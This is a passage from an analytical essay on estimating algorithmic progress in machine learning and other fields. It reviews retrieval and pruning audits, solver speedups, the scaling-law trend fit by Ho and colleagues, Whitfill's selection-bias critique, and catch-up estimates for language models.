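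We can roughly test whether gains add up by comparing them with the rise in the best score. The best score on Robust04 rose from 0.333 in 2004 to 0.369 in 2009, and no later result in the survey came close, so the total rise over the whole period was about 0.035. DRMM, a neural model from 2016, was reported to improve on its own baseline by 0.024. Two gains of that size would add up to more than the entire field's improvement.

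Yang and colleagues then added DRMM and four other neural models to the tuned BM25 and RM3. Only DRMM produced a statistically significant improvement, of 0.012 to 0.014 depending on how they split the data. About half of its original gain remained over a much stronger baseline, and the other four models added little or nothing. The experiment used one set of implementations trained on little data, and the models may do better with the click records that search companies hold.

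The flat trend is probably not due to a ceiling on the scores. Lin calculated that picking the best RM3 settings for each query separately would raise average precision from 0.302 to 0.440. No real system can do that without knowing the answers, but the result shows that even the old method could produce much better rankings.

The flat period ended abruptly in January 2019, the same month Yang and colleagues carried out their survey. Nogueira and Cho used BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on large amounts of text, to rank passages from web pages. According to *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), the best score on the public MS MARCO leaderboard rose from 0.281 to 0.359 in less than a week. BM25 scored 0.165. At least two other teams confirmed the result within weeks, and at that year's TREC the BERT-based systems did substantially better than earlier neural ones,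 whichever team had built them. Lin took back his doubts in *The neural hype, justified!* (December 2019).

In 2020 Yates and colleagues repeated the comparison with more of the pre-BERT models and entirely different code, and again most failed to beat a tuned keyword search. But a forecast of the next few years of retrieval based on the flat decade would have been badly wrong, because BERT, a general language model that wasn't designed for search, improved results substantially. A failed additivity test is therefore much weaker evidence about future progress than about the claims already published.

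Other fields have had similar audits. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach could reproduce only 7 of 18 neural recommendation methods, and comparatively simple methods often beat 6 of those 7. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim retrained methods that learn how similar two images are, and found that the gains reported over more than a decade were marginal at best.

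### Eighty-one papers on pruning

For network pruning, nobody can calculate the two sides of the test. Pruning removes parameters from a trained network so that it takes less memory or computation to run. Because it mostly saves resources when a model is used, not when it is trained, its gains would hardly enter an estimate of training efficiency, but its literature has the same problems as those of subfields whose gains would. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) gathered 81 papers, all but two from 2010 or later, and tried to work out which methods were best and how much the field had progressed.

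The results in 81 papers on neural network pruning were too hard to compare to show whether the subfield's gains added up. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no earlier pruning method, and another quarter with just one. Dozens of the methods were never used as a comparison in later papers. The papers used 49 datasets and 132 network designs in 195 combinations, and the most popular combination appeared in only 22 papers. On the four most common combinations, excluding a very easy dataset of handwritten digits, newer methods did not consistently beat older ones. Some of the methods also repeated older ideas. For example, a 2015 paper reintroduced removing the smallest parameters, an idea from 1989.

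The measurements were also unreliable. Different papers reported that running the same network, AlexNet, took 371 million, 724 million or 1.5 billion operations. Pruning methods often differed in accuracy by well under one percentage point, and the choice of how to retrain a network after pruning affected the results almost as much as the choice of pruning method.

Blalock and colleagues then pruned more than 800 networks. Methods that compared parameters across the whole network gave better accuracy for a given size, while methods that worked layer by layer gave better accuracy for a given theoretical speedup, so researchers could make either kind look better by choosing which measure to report. The comparison also depended on the starting network. When they trained two copies of one design with different learning rates, two pruning methods did about equally well on one copy but not on the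 other. In one extreme setting, changing only the random seed moved accuracy from 61% to 88%.

Many papers have independently found that pruning can remove a large share of a network's parameters with little or no loss of accuracy, and that sensible methods beat random removal at high compression. Blalock and colleagues also concluded from the published numbers that switching to a better network design usually helps more than pruning does. But the literature doesn't show how fast pruning methods have improved, so a forecaster should treat the rate of improvement in such a field as unknown rather than zero.

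### Fields that measured their total gain

In some fields, people have measured the total gain directly by running old and new software on the same problems. Ho and colleagues review several of these fields and find that algorithmic progress often had the same effect as doubling the available computation every one to two years, though the rate varies a lot between fields and problem sizes.

Linear programming means finding the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, under many constraints. In mixed-integer programming, some of the quantities must also be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared solvers from both ends of those two decades. On average, algorithms had become about 9 times faster for linear problems and 50 times faster for mixed-integer ones, while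 hardware had become about 20 times faster. The speedups varied widely around these averages. The averages also understate the progress, because today's solvers finish in seconds many problems that the old ones could not solve.

An earlier comparison gives a much faster rate. Hernandez and Brown used data from Robert Bixby on 1,892 real mixed-integer problems and found that the software's speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years, which compounds to several hundred thousandfold. A gain of 50x in about 19 years is a doubling about every 40 months. The two studies cover different years and different problems, and Bixby was the head of Gurobi, a company that sells such a solver, so he had a reason to show large gains. But his test stopped each attempt after 30,000 seconds, which made the older solvers look faster than they were because they probably hit the limit more often. Both studies find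 large real progress, but a forecaster has to choose between rates that differ by a factor of three.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) credits the solver gains to decades of small improvements to different components and says that no single technique explains the total. But at least one jump was large. Bixby's history of commercial solvers, as presented in *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), includes an almost tenfold speedup between two consecutive versions, when the developers added cutting planes (extra constraints that rule out fractional solutions) and supporting features. Bixby's chart labels this jump "Mining Theoretical Backlog". The two accounts are compatible, because on a logarithmic scale a tenfold speedup is only about a sixth of a gain of several hundred thousand.

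SAT solvers decide whether the variables in a long logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. This problem comes up in checking chip designs, for example. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old and new solvers on an old and a new computer, using 200 formulas and allowing 15 minutes per formula. The table gives the number of formulas solved.

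| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Three solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 37 to 73 | 71 to 93 |
| Three solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 77 to 106 | 188 to 195 |

On average, the newer computer alone added about 27 solved formulas and the newer software alone about 41. Together they added 138, about twice the sum. The oldest solver, Grasp, solved 73 formulas on the 1999 machine and only 76 on the one from 2019. The number of solved formulas is a crude scale, and part of the extra gain from combining the two could come from how difficulty is spread over the 200 formulas. Still, the share of progress due to algorithms depends on the computer used to measure it.

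For chess, the evidence is less direct. Hernandez and Brown cite a 2013 study by Katja Grace that also covered Go, physics simulations and solvers. For the two games, she estimated from the literature how much playing strength a doubling of hardware adds, and attributed the remaining improvement to software. Across all these fields, gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, and they mostly came in small steps. Image classification, where training computation fell 44-fold over seven years, belongs with these fields too.

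None of these studies added up the claims of individual papers, so solver papers may have exaggerated as much as retrieval papers did. The measured totals show only that enough of the improvements were real and worked together in one program. Grace warned that her estimates are optimistic, because people notice fast-moving problems and because problems with good measures probably improve faster. A comparison between successful and unsuccessful fields has the same bias.

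### What makes gains accumulate

Researchers who criticise their own field often ask for a shared task with a frozen evaluation. Retrieval had one in Robust04, which didn't change for fifteen years, yet the field published 109 papers with little overall improvement. Researchers also shared less than it appears, since the 108 papers in the earlier survey used 83 variants of 11 basic collections. A frozen test clearly isn't enough to make gains add up, but it lets someone notice when they don't. Kharazmi and colleagues describe how the organisers of a yearly music-retrieval evaluation charted the best scores, saw that some tasks had stopped improving, and prompted researchers to move on to others. In machine learning, models may master a frozen test too soon for it to be useful in this way. Hernandez and Brown note that models reached human level on GLUE, a set of language tasks, in only nine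 months.

Requiring each paper to beat the previous best result has better support, at least in theory, because that is exactly the condition under which the claims in the formula add up. Lin says that researchers in language processing customarily copy the results table from the last leading paper and add a row, while those in retrieval choose their own baselines. Copying can spread an undertuned baseline, as happened with the AdamW settings from GPT-3. Researchers also need to know the latest scores, and Ritzert's audit of graph learning suggests that many still don't. Armstrong and colleagues built a public database of retrieval results to solve this, but according to Lin it was never widely adopted. Lin proposes that conference chairs refuse papers with weak baselines, which might work, though he cites no trial of it.

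Gains also have to be larger than the noise between runs, or researchers can't tell which methods to build on. Suppose a new method and an old one are equally good, and the accuracy of each varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If a researcher runs each once, the new one will come out at least half a point ahead about 24% of the time. Published differences between pruning methods were often about half a point. BERT's gain of eight points was large enough to see without statistics. Small improvements can still accumulate, as they did in solvers, if the test is good enough to detect them. Bixby measured total time over nearly two thousand problems, which averages out much of the noise.

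Replication that takes too much time or compute can probably stop a field from correcting itself, but quick replication doesn't seem to be enough to make correction happen. It did help BERT, because the method was simple and the data were public, so other teams needed only weeks to confirm the results. But earlier retrieval methods were also quick to check. Yang and colleagues trained DRMM in about a minute on one graphics card, and the slower models in a few hours. For years hardly anyone ran such checks, because researchers got little credit for them.

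The last proposed explanation is that users lose money when a method fails. This fits mixed-integer programming well, because companies pay for these solvers and can time them on their own problems. It fits SAT and chess less well. SAT researchers had regular competitions, and several of the strongest solvers are free. Few technologies have attracted more money than search, yet the academic papers on it showed little progress, perhaps because the large search companies tested methods on private data and didn't need the published scores. Commercial pressure probably improves the methods that customers use, which may not be the ones in the literature.

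These conclusions rest on perhaps eight fields, and several of the five conditions tend to occur together. No one has tested a condition by imposing it on only half of a field. The cases are consistent with all five conditions causing progress, but also with fast progress attracting competitions, customers and careful measurement.

### Sound rankings and unsound scores

Benchmark results can still be informative despite the failures above. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) that the order of the models on a benchmark can be reliable even when their scores are not. The standard evidence is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage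 points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and an improvement on the old test usually went with a larger one on the new test. Researchers had therefore made real progress even though they had spent years tuning models to the same set of images.

To test whether progress on one benchmark carries over to others, Salaudeen and Hardt trained the main ImageNet designs from scratch on a dataset of the same scale as ImageNet but with very different content (*ImageNot*, 2024). The designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

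This is good evidence for whole network designs in image classification, where the differences between generations are large and the researchers ran every model the same way. It applies poorly to the smaller changes that most papers propose. In the pruning experiments, one method consistently beat another on one network but lost to it on a second, even though the images were the same. In retrieval, scores on two tasks in a single survey moved in different directions. The rankings in those two literatures also came from numbers that each team produced with its own tuning, so the argument for sound rankings doesn't really apply to them.

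Even a perfect ranking doesn't show how much better the new model is. Estimating algorithmic progress requires knowing how much less computation the new model needs, but a ranking would look the same whether each model needed 5% or 80% less than the last.

### A checklist for placing a subfield

The questions below run roughly from the best-supported sign to the weakest.

| Question about the subfield | What a "yes" is worth |
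|---|---|
| Has someone run old and new systems on the same problems and found a large gain? | Strong evidence of real progress on those problems. The rate can still differ severalfold between studies. |
| Has the best score on one fixed test risen about as much as the papers claim in total? | Strong evidence that past claims were sound. A "no" discredits their sum, but retrieval shows that it predicts little about the future. |
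| Do new papers start from the best earlier result, and tune it? | Good support from logic and from the retrieval studies. No field has tested what happens when conferences enforce it. |
| Are typical gains clearly larger than the differences between seeds and training settings? | Good support as a reason to believe a single claim. It is not a requirement for progress, since small gains accumulated in solvers. |
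| Do other teams reproduce important results within weeks or months? | Moderate support. It matters whether they actually do so, because in retrieval they could have and mostly didn't. |
| Do paying users choose between the published methods? | Weak support, mainly from one family of solvers. |

If the answer to the first question is "yes", a forecaster has a total to work with, and the individual claims hardly matter. If the answers to the first two questions are "no" or "nobody knows", a forecaster can't get a rate of progress from the published gains, however many there are. Optimizers for language models are somewhere in between, because their gain is real but much smaller than most of the papers claimed.

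## Fitting a trend to published models

Running old and new systems side by side is harder for language models than for solvers, because an old design might need an impractical amount of computation to match a modern model. The best-known end-to-end estimates for language models therefore fit a trend to published results. Researchers first tried this on image recognition, where an estimate based on retraining the models already existed.

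### Two estimates from image recognition

Hernandez and Brown took AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet as a fixed target and counted how much computation newer networks needed to reach it. They covered fifteen newer designs, mostly using public code with its suggested settings. VGG-11, from 2014, needed 38% more computation than AlexNet. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed the least. It reached the target after 4 passes through the images, compared with AlexNet's 90, and each pass took about half as much computation. Together these savings give the 44x gain, which means the computation needed halved about every 16 months. Progress in translation was much faster, with a 2017 transformer matching a 2014 system using 1/61 of the computation.

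AlexNet used the learning-rate schedule from its original paper, not the smoother one that helped the newer networks. Hernandez and Brown tried other learning rates on one newer network and found that the suggested ones worked best, but they report no such search for AlexNet.

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used published ImageNet results instead of retraining models. They modelled accuracy as the product of two S-shaped curves, one rising with computation and the other with the number of training images, and let both curves shift with the year of publication. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy halved every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

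They give two reasons why their estimate differs from 16 months, and neither is convincing. The first is that AlexNet's accuracy is a low target, which old designs can reach by using more computation. The target does matter at the high end, as their estimated halving time falls from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy to 0.7 months at 88%. But 60% is close to AlexNet's accuracy as they measure it, and 7.7 months is still less than half of 16. The second reason is that faster software libraries also help the retrained old models, which hides some of the progress. But a faster library does the same arithmetic in less time, so it shouldn't change a FLOP count unless someone inferred that count from the training time. A better explanation may be that Hernandez and Brown trained nearly all the newer networks with one recipe, so improvements in the recipe would count only in the study that used each paper's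 own results.

Erdil and Besiroglu left out later re-implementations of older models because they found the reported performance unreliable. This kept many weak baselines out of their data, since it left only the versions of old methods that their inventors trained.

### The language-model estimate step by step

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models from 2012 to 2023. They gathered results from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. The tests use three standard collections of text: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which come from Wikipedia, and the older Penn Treebank. The score is perplexity, e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Of more than 400 models, 231 had a usable score, a date, a parameter count and a known amount of training text. The main analysis uses at most three models from any one paper.

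The fit starts from the scaling law that ties loss to the number of parameters N and the amount of text D. Ho and colleagues assume that better algorithms make a model perform as if it had more of both, and that this advantage grows exponentially with t, the time in years since a fixed starting date. They also drop the loss floor E, which their data could not pin down. The result is an augmented scaling law:

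$$L = A\,N^{-\alpha}\,e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}}\,t} + B\,D^{-\beta}\,e^{-\beta_{\text{year}}\,t}$$

The exponents α and β describe how quickly the loss falls when a developer adds parameters or text without changing the algorithm. The coefficients α_year and β_year describe how quickly it falls over time when the size stays the same. Dividing the second kind by the first converts a year of progress into an equivalent increase in size. Because computation is proportional to N times D, the two growth rates add up:

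$$g = \frac{\alpha_{\text{year}}}{\alpha} + \frac{\beta_{\text{year}}}{\beta}, \qquad \text{halving time} = \frac{\ln 2}{g}$$

The fitted values for the parameter term are 0.004 and 0.068, a ratio of 0.06. Those for the data term are 0.036 and 0.040, a ratio of 0.90. The ratios sum to 0.96 per year, which gives a halving time of 8.7 months. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to 100 random resamples of their data, the median halving time was 8.4 months.

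On these numbers, nearly all the progress came from using text more efficiently, but that split is unreliable. Neither yearly coefficient differs significantly from zero on its own, and in the resamples one tends to fall when the other rises. Their sum is much more stable. The final rate is also very sensitive to β, because the calculation divides by β and β is very small. Doubling β from 0.040 to 0.080, with nothing else changed, would halve the data part of the rate.

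To choose this formula, Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants: 15 structures, each with six strengths of a penalty that discourages large coefficients. They fitted each variant to all the models but one, predicted the missing one, and repeated this for every model. The structure they picked has separate values of A and B for each of the three texts but shares everything else. Its average squared error was 0.0486. The variant with the lowest error, 0.0485, had two more parameters and gave a different rate for each text. Variants without any algorithmic progress had errors of 0.063 to 0.067.

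The comparison shows that a model's date helps predict its performance even when its size is known, but not that the fit divides the improvement correctly between size and date. If developers with better algorithms also tended to train larger models, the omitted model would follow the same pattern as the others, and a formula that divided the improvement wrongly could still predict its performance well.

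### Different intervals and the total of 22,000x

The central estimate has stayed at about 8 months, but the published intervals differ a lot. The preprint's abstract gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months, while the conference version by Ho and colleagues gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Anson Ho, one of the paper's two lead authors, reviews the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and gives a third interval, whose greater width he attributes to updated data. He also says that an outside researcher found a bug in the paper's code, which barely changed the numbers.

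| Source | Central estimate | Interval | As a yearly multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, preprint, chosen formula | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months (95%) | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| Ho and colleagues, preprint, ten best variants combined | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 months (95%) | 1.6x to 256x |
| Ho and colleagues, conference version | About 8 months | 2 to 22 months (90%) | 1.5x to 64x |
| Epoch AI, 2026 review | 3x per year | 1.5x to 64x (95%) | 1.5x to 64x |

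The last two intervals have the same bounds after conversion, although one is labeled 90% and the other 95%. Either is a better guide than the narrow interval in the preprint, which covers only the uncertainty within one formula. The estimate also depends on how D is defined. When Ho and colleagues counted repeated passes through the same text and dropped the roughly 90 models for which the number of passes was unknown, the median halving time fell to 3.5 months. When they kept those models and assumed a single pass, it was 9.1 months.

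Ho and colleagues extrapolated their trend from 2014 to 2023 and concluded that better algorithms had helped as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computation would have. This estimate is less robust than the halving time. A halving time of 8.4 months gives only about a 7,400-fold gain over nine years, and a 22,000-fold gain requires a halving time of 7.5 months. The two ends of the preprint's narrow interval for the halving time give gains of about 190-fold and 17 million-fold.

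Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive. No comparison in their dataset shows a gain of even 10,000x, and some improvements help large models much more than small ones. The researchers also made a rougher check that needs no scaling law. For models that perform about as well as a well-known one, they tracked how training computation fell over time. It halved every 5.9 months for models at GPT-2's level, every 6.9 months at Gopher's and every 14.9 months at Megatron-LM's. Each trend is based on few models, but they suggest a pace similar to that of the main fit.

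### Where weak baselines enter the fit

Ho and colleagues list many limitations, including sparse data before 2017, changes in how researchers evaluated models, and the fact that better algorithms and larger models arrived together. The list doesn't include how well the models were tuned. Erdil and Besiroglu exclude re-implementations but don't otherwise discuss tuning. Hernandez and Brown say the most about it, partly because they had to choose the settings themselves.

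Poor tuning biases the estimated rate of progress only if tuning quality changes over time. If every model in the dataset wastes half of its computation because of poor settings, the loss is too high everywhere, but the constants A and B absorb the difference and the estimated rate stays the same. The estimated rate is too high if only the early models are badly tuned, and too low if only the recent ones are.

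Suppose that waste made early models use w times as much computation as they would have with recent models' level of waste, and that this difference disappeared steadily over nine years. The fit then overstates the continuous growth rate by ln(w)/9 per year. The table applies this correction to a measured halving time of 8.4 months, using hypothetical values of w.

| Difference in tuning | Corrected halving time | Corrected nine-year total |
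|---|---|---|
| Early models wasted 10x more | 11.3 months | 740x |
| Early models wasted 4x more | 9.9 months | 1,900x |
| Early models wasted 2x more | 9.1 months | 3,700x |
| No difference | 8.4 months | 7,400x |
| Recent models wasted 2x more | 7.8 months | 15,000x |

The learning-rate changes in the optimizer tests and in Hernandez and Brown's experiments made a difference of roughly 2 to 4x. Differences of that size would move the halving time by a month or two, well within any of the published intervals. The correction is larger if the tuning improved over a shorter period. If a factor of 4 disappeared within five years, the halving time during those years would be 11.7 months. The few models from before 2017 also strongly influence where the trend starts, so a handful of badly trained ones could have a disproportionate effect.

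The bias could go either way. Early researchers knew less about good settings, which raises the estimate. But they could retrain their small models many times, while the developer of a very large model gets only one or two attempts at full size, which lowers it. Retuned models are a further complication. Melis and colleagues retuned the LSTM, a 1997 design, and tested it on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, two of the three texts in the dataset. If a model like this is dated by its retuning, the fit counts its better settings as algorithmic progress of the late 2010s, which is right only if those settings were new.

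Weak baselines can also enter the dataset directly. When a paper reported several models, Ho and colleagues included those that differed significantly in their algorithms, and some of these may be older methods trained for comparison. These runs carry the new paper's date, so a badly tuned LSTM from a 2021 paper would count as a poor 2021 model and lower the estimated rate of progress. Multiplying the gains that papers claim has the opposite effect, because a weak baseline always inflates the total.

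This effect is probably small. For papers with ten or more models, Ho and colleagues favored the results with the lowest perplexity and left out minor variations. They also ran a version that included all the models from each paper and accounted for similarities between them. That version should have included more comparison runs, but the halving time hardly changed, at 8.1 months.

Changes in the tests look like a bigger problem. According to Ho and colleagues, a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%. Splitting text into pieces of words rather than whole words has lowered the perplexity of an otherwise unchanged LSTM by about 30%, as much as three years of progress. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to the training text lowered perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59, equivalent to nearly four years of progress. A model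 does better on a test drawn from Wikipedia if it has trained on Wikipedia, whatever its algorithm. Ho and colleagues also calculate that the reduction in loss from longer context (the amount of preceding text a model can use) may be 10 to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress.

They argue that such changes are too small from one year to the next to explain the trend. Their best evidence is that adding a term for vocabulary size to the formula gave a halving time of 8.0 months. This result eases the concern about word pieces more than the one about Wikipedia, because the added term doesn't adjust for the content of the training text.

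### Selection bias from developers' choices

Whitfill (2025) raised a more basic objection in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Ho and colleagues' formula implies that all developers training models in a given year have equally good algorithms. But some have better algorithms than others, and developers choose how much data and computation to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If that choice depends on the quality of the algorithm, the fit gives a wrong estimate of progress even with unlimited data.

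Whitfill shows this for a simplified case in which only the amount of text limits performance. Let ε stand for how much better a developer's algorithm is than the average for its year. Taking logarithms of the data term gives

$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}\,t - \beta\varepsilon.$$

Nobody observes ε, so the regression leaves it out. This does no harm if ε is unrelated to D. Now suppose that it is related. Let s be the yearly growth of ln D, and let k be the slope that connects ε to the amount by which a developer's ln D exceeds the trend for its year. A positive k means that developers with unusually large datasets also have unusually good algorithms. Then ε equals k times (ln D − s·t), plus a constant and some noise. Substituting this into the equation gives

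$$\ln L = \text{constant} - \beta(1+k)\ln D - (\beta_{\text{year}} - \beta k s)\,t + \text{noise}.$$

The regression therefore finds β(1 + k) where it should find β, and it gets the yearly coefficient wrong too. Let g now be the true rate of progress in data efficiency, β_year/β. The estimated rate is

$$\hat g = \frac{g - ks}{1+k}.$$

The estimate is too low if k is positive, because the fit attributes some of the benefit of good algorithms to large datasets, and too high if k is between −1 and 0. As long as datasets are growing, both errors bias the estimate in the same direction.

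To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran a simulation with the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data. He set the true rate to 45% per year (a halving time of about 18 months), roughly half the rate they had found. The estimated rate was 16.5% (about 50 months) when the correlation between dataset size and algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% (about 9 months) when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the exact figures seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed algorithms vary between developers.

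He finds it hard to say whether the correlation is positive or negative. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best researchers, which would make it positive. But a company with much better algorithms might win with a modest dataset and have no reason to build a larger one. ε also includes tuning, which probably lowers the correlation because researchers can tune only small models thoroughly. Poor tuning of large models can therefore raise the estimated rate even if average tuning quality never changes.

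### The factor of nine

Whitfill also offers some evidence about the direction. This selection can't affect experiments that vary the amount of text while keeping the algorithm fixed, and those experiments give a β of about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The rate is β_year divided by β, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 makes it about nine times smaller. Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument", because the two numbers could differ for many other reasons.

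The factor of nine divides the growth rate, which is the logarithm of the gain. So it does not turn 22,000x into 22,000/9, or about 2,400x. The corrected total is

$$22{,}000^{1/9} = e^{10/9} \approx 3.$$

Nine years of research would then have produced about as much progress as Ho and colleagues attribute to one year. The halving time would be over six years, and the yearly multiplier would be about 1.12x.

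Direct experiments make a total as low as 3x very unlikely. The corrected rule for dividing computation between model size and training text saved 2 to 4x in computation for the largest models of its time, which could alone account for the 3x. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach interpolates a gain of 155x between 2012 and 2023 from his group's experiments, for models trained with about 10^18 FLOP. That is 1.58x per year, or about 60x over nine years. He finds a similar pace in a public contest to train a small model quickly.

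At that scale, the experiments support a growth rate a little under half of Ho and colleagues' estimate. The experiments leave out improvements in training data, which the fitted trend includes, so the real discrepancy is probably smaller. At much larger scales, Gundlach and colleagues can account for most of the 22,000x gain, mainly through improvements whose benefits grow with computation.

Whitfill's own formula gives another reason to reject the full factor. His calculation corrects β but leaves β_year alone, although the same selection distorts both. His two simulation results fit the formula if the datasets in the sample grew about 2.6-fold per year, which makes s about 0.95. If selection alone had pushed β from 0.37 down to 0.04, k would be −0.89, and the true rate in the simplified case would be

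$$g = 0.108 \times (0.90 + 0.95) - 0.95 \approx -0.75.$$

If selection explained the gap between the exponents, algorithms would have had to lose about half their efficiency every year. That is implausible, so something else must explain most of the gap. If algorithms didn't get worse, selection can't have reduced β by more than about half.

The missing loss floor probably explains another part. When a model's loss is 3.0 and the floor is 1.9, more data can remove at most 1.1. A formula without a floor expresses the same improvement as a percentage of the whole 3.0, so its exponent is about a third as large. The yearly coefficient shrinks by about the same factor, so the rate of progress, which is the ratio between the two, hardly changes.

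Ho and colleagues considered this explanation but gave it little weight, because adding a floor to their formula barely changed the exponents. But the fitted floor was close to zero for all three texts, so the test was not very informative. They prefer the explanation that about 80% of their models with known computation lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, where scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes.

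Whitfill's general point still holds despite these objections. The fit can be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction. The published intervals don't account for this error, because resampling the same models reproduces the same selection.

### What the authors say now

In the Epoch AI review, Ho accepts that the assumption of equal algorithms is "clearly false" and calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still believes that the computation needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year. He argues that different methods give similar answers, which also agree with numbers reported by AI companies. He also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much newer OpenAI model that used about the same training computation and scores far better on a test of general knowledge. He derives a rate of 2 to 5x per year from this comparison.

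The agreement between methods provides less support than it appears to, because most of them use observed models that developers chose to train and so may share the same bias. Whitfill says that this problem affects almost all attempts to infer algorithmic progress from such data. GPT-3 is also a weak baseline. It was trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter, while a later rule recommends about 20, so some of the gain since then comes from correcting that one mistake.

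Even so, Whitfill doesn't seem to believe progress is as slow as 1.12x per year. In 2025, he and two colleagues used a statistical model that includes newer systems to estimate progress at 3x per year, with an interval from 2x to 40x, according to Epoch AI's review. Ho and Whitfill have since argued in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data are less reliable than most people realize.

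Whitfill's note suggests two ways to get better evidence. One is to find an outside event that changes how much computation some developers use without affecting the quality of their algorithms. Such events are probably rare, since a developer who runs short of chips has a strong reason to work on efficiency. The other is to run experiments in which the researcher, not the developer, decides how much computation each algorithm gets.

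## Tracking the cheapest model at each capability level

The trend for language models from 2012 to 2023 depends on a formula that links loss to model size, data and time, but a simpler method needs no such formula. An analyst picks a capability level, such as a score of 40 on some index, and keeps each model that reached it with less training computation than any earlier model that did. They then plot the logarithm of these models' training computation against release date and fit a line. If the line falls by s factors of ten per year, the yearly multiplier is 10^s.

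This method measures catch-up progress, the fall in the cost of matching a capability that someone has already reached. Its estimates tend to be far above 3x per year, and only part of the difference seems to come from better algorithms.

### Scher's 16x to 60x per year

The best-known recent estimate is by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he combined Epoch AI's figures for training computation with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks. He fitted a line for every fifth point on the index, using only models whose computation figures Epoch AI considers at least "likely" to be right.

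| Score to reach | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16x |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70x |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11x |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9x |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210x |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17x |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26x |
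| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16x |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000x |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2x |
| 55 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 11x |
| 60 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 6x |

The median slope gives 16x per year, a halving time of 2.9 months. Scher also averaged the logarithms of the rates with weights he chose by judgment, giving no weight to scores of 50 and above. This weighted average is 57x, which he rounds to 60x, and it is the source of the highest figure in Barnett's range. Without the score of 45, it would be about 25x.

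The twelve lines also provide less evidence than twelve independent lines would, because a model that scores 50 qualifies at every lower level too. Five of the lines end with a release on the same day in September 2025.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with roughly a tenth of the training computation, which fits a rate of about 40x per year. But the newer model was a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, and it cost more to run on the benchmarks. Before the final stages of training, the two models were about equally capable. Considering other evidence as well, Scher expected catch-up progress of 20x over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

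### Estimates from Epoch AI's capabilities index

Anson Ho has since worked on an estimate that covers newer models than the 2012 to 2023 trend does. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, now the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that a model m scores

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

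on benchmark b, where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Fitting this to 1,324 scores makes it possible to compare models that took different tests.

For their main estimate, they then relate capability to training computation F:

$$C_m = k\ln F_m + q_m, \qquad \text{yearly multiplier} = e^{\Delta q/k}$$

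Here q is the quality of a model's algorithms and data, and Δq is its yearly rise among the most capable models. The value of k is estimated from families of models that a developer trained at several sizes with the same recipe. With k = 0.168 and Δq = 0.297, the multiplier is about 6x per year. But k comes from only twelve models, all from Meta's Llama series. Using only the Llama 2 family gives 4x per year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20x.

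They tried several other methods on the same scale, including the line through the cheapest models.

| Method | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from three Llama families, without distilled models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| One regression on computation and release date | 20x | 7x to 40x |
| k from all models, ignoring release date | 2.7x | 1.1x to 6.5x |
| Cheapest models within each band of capability | 10x | 2x to 400x |

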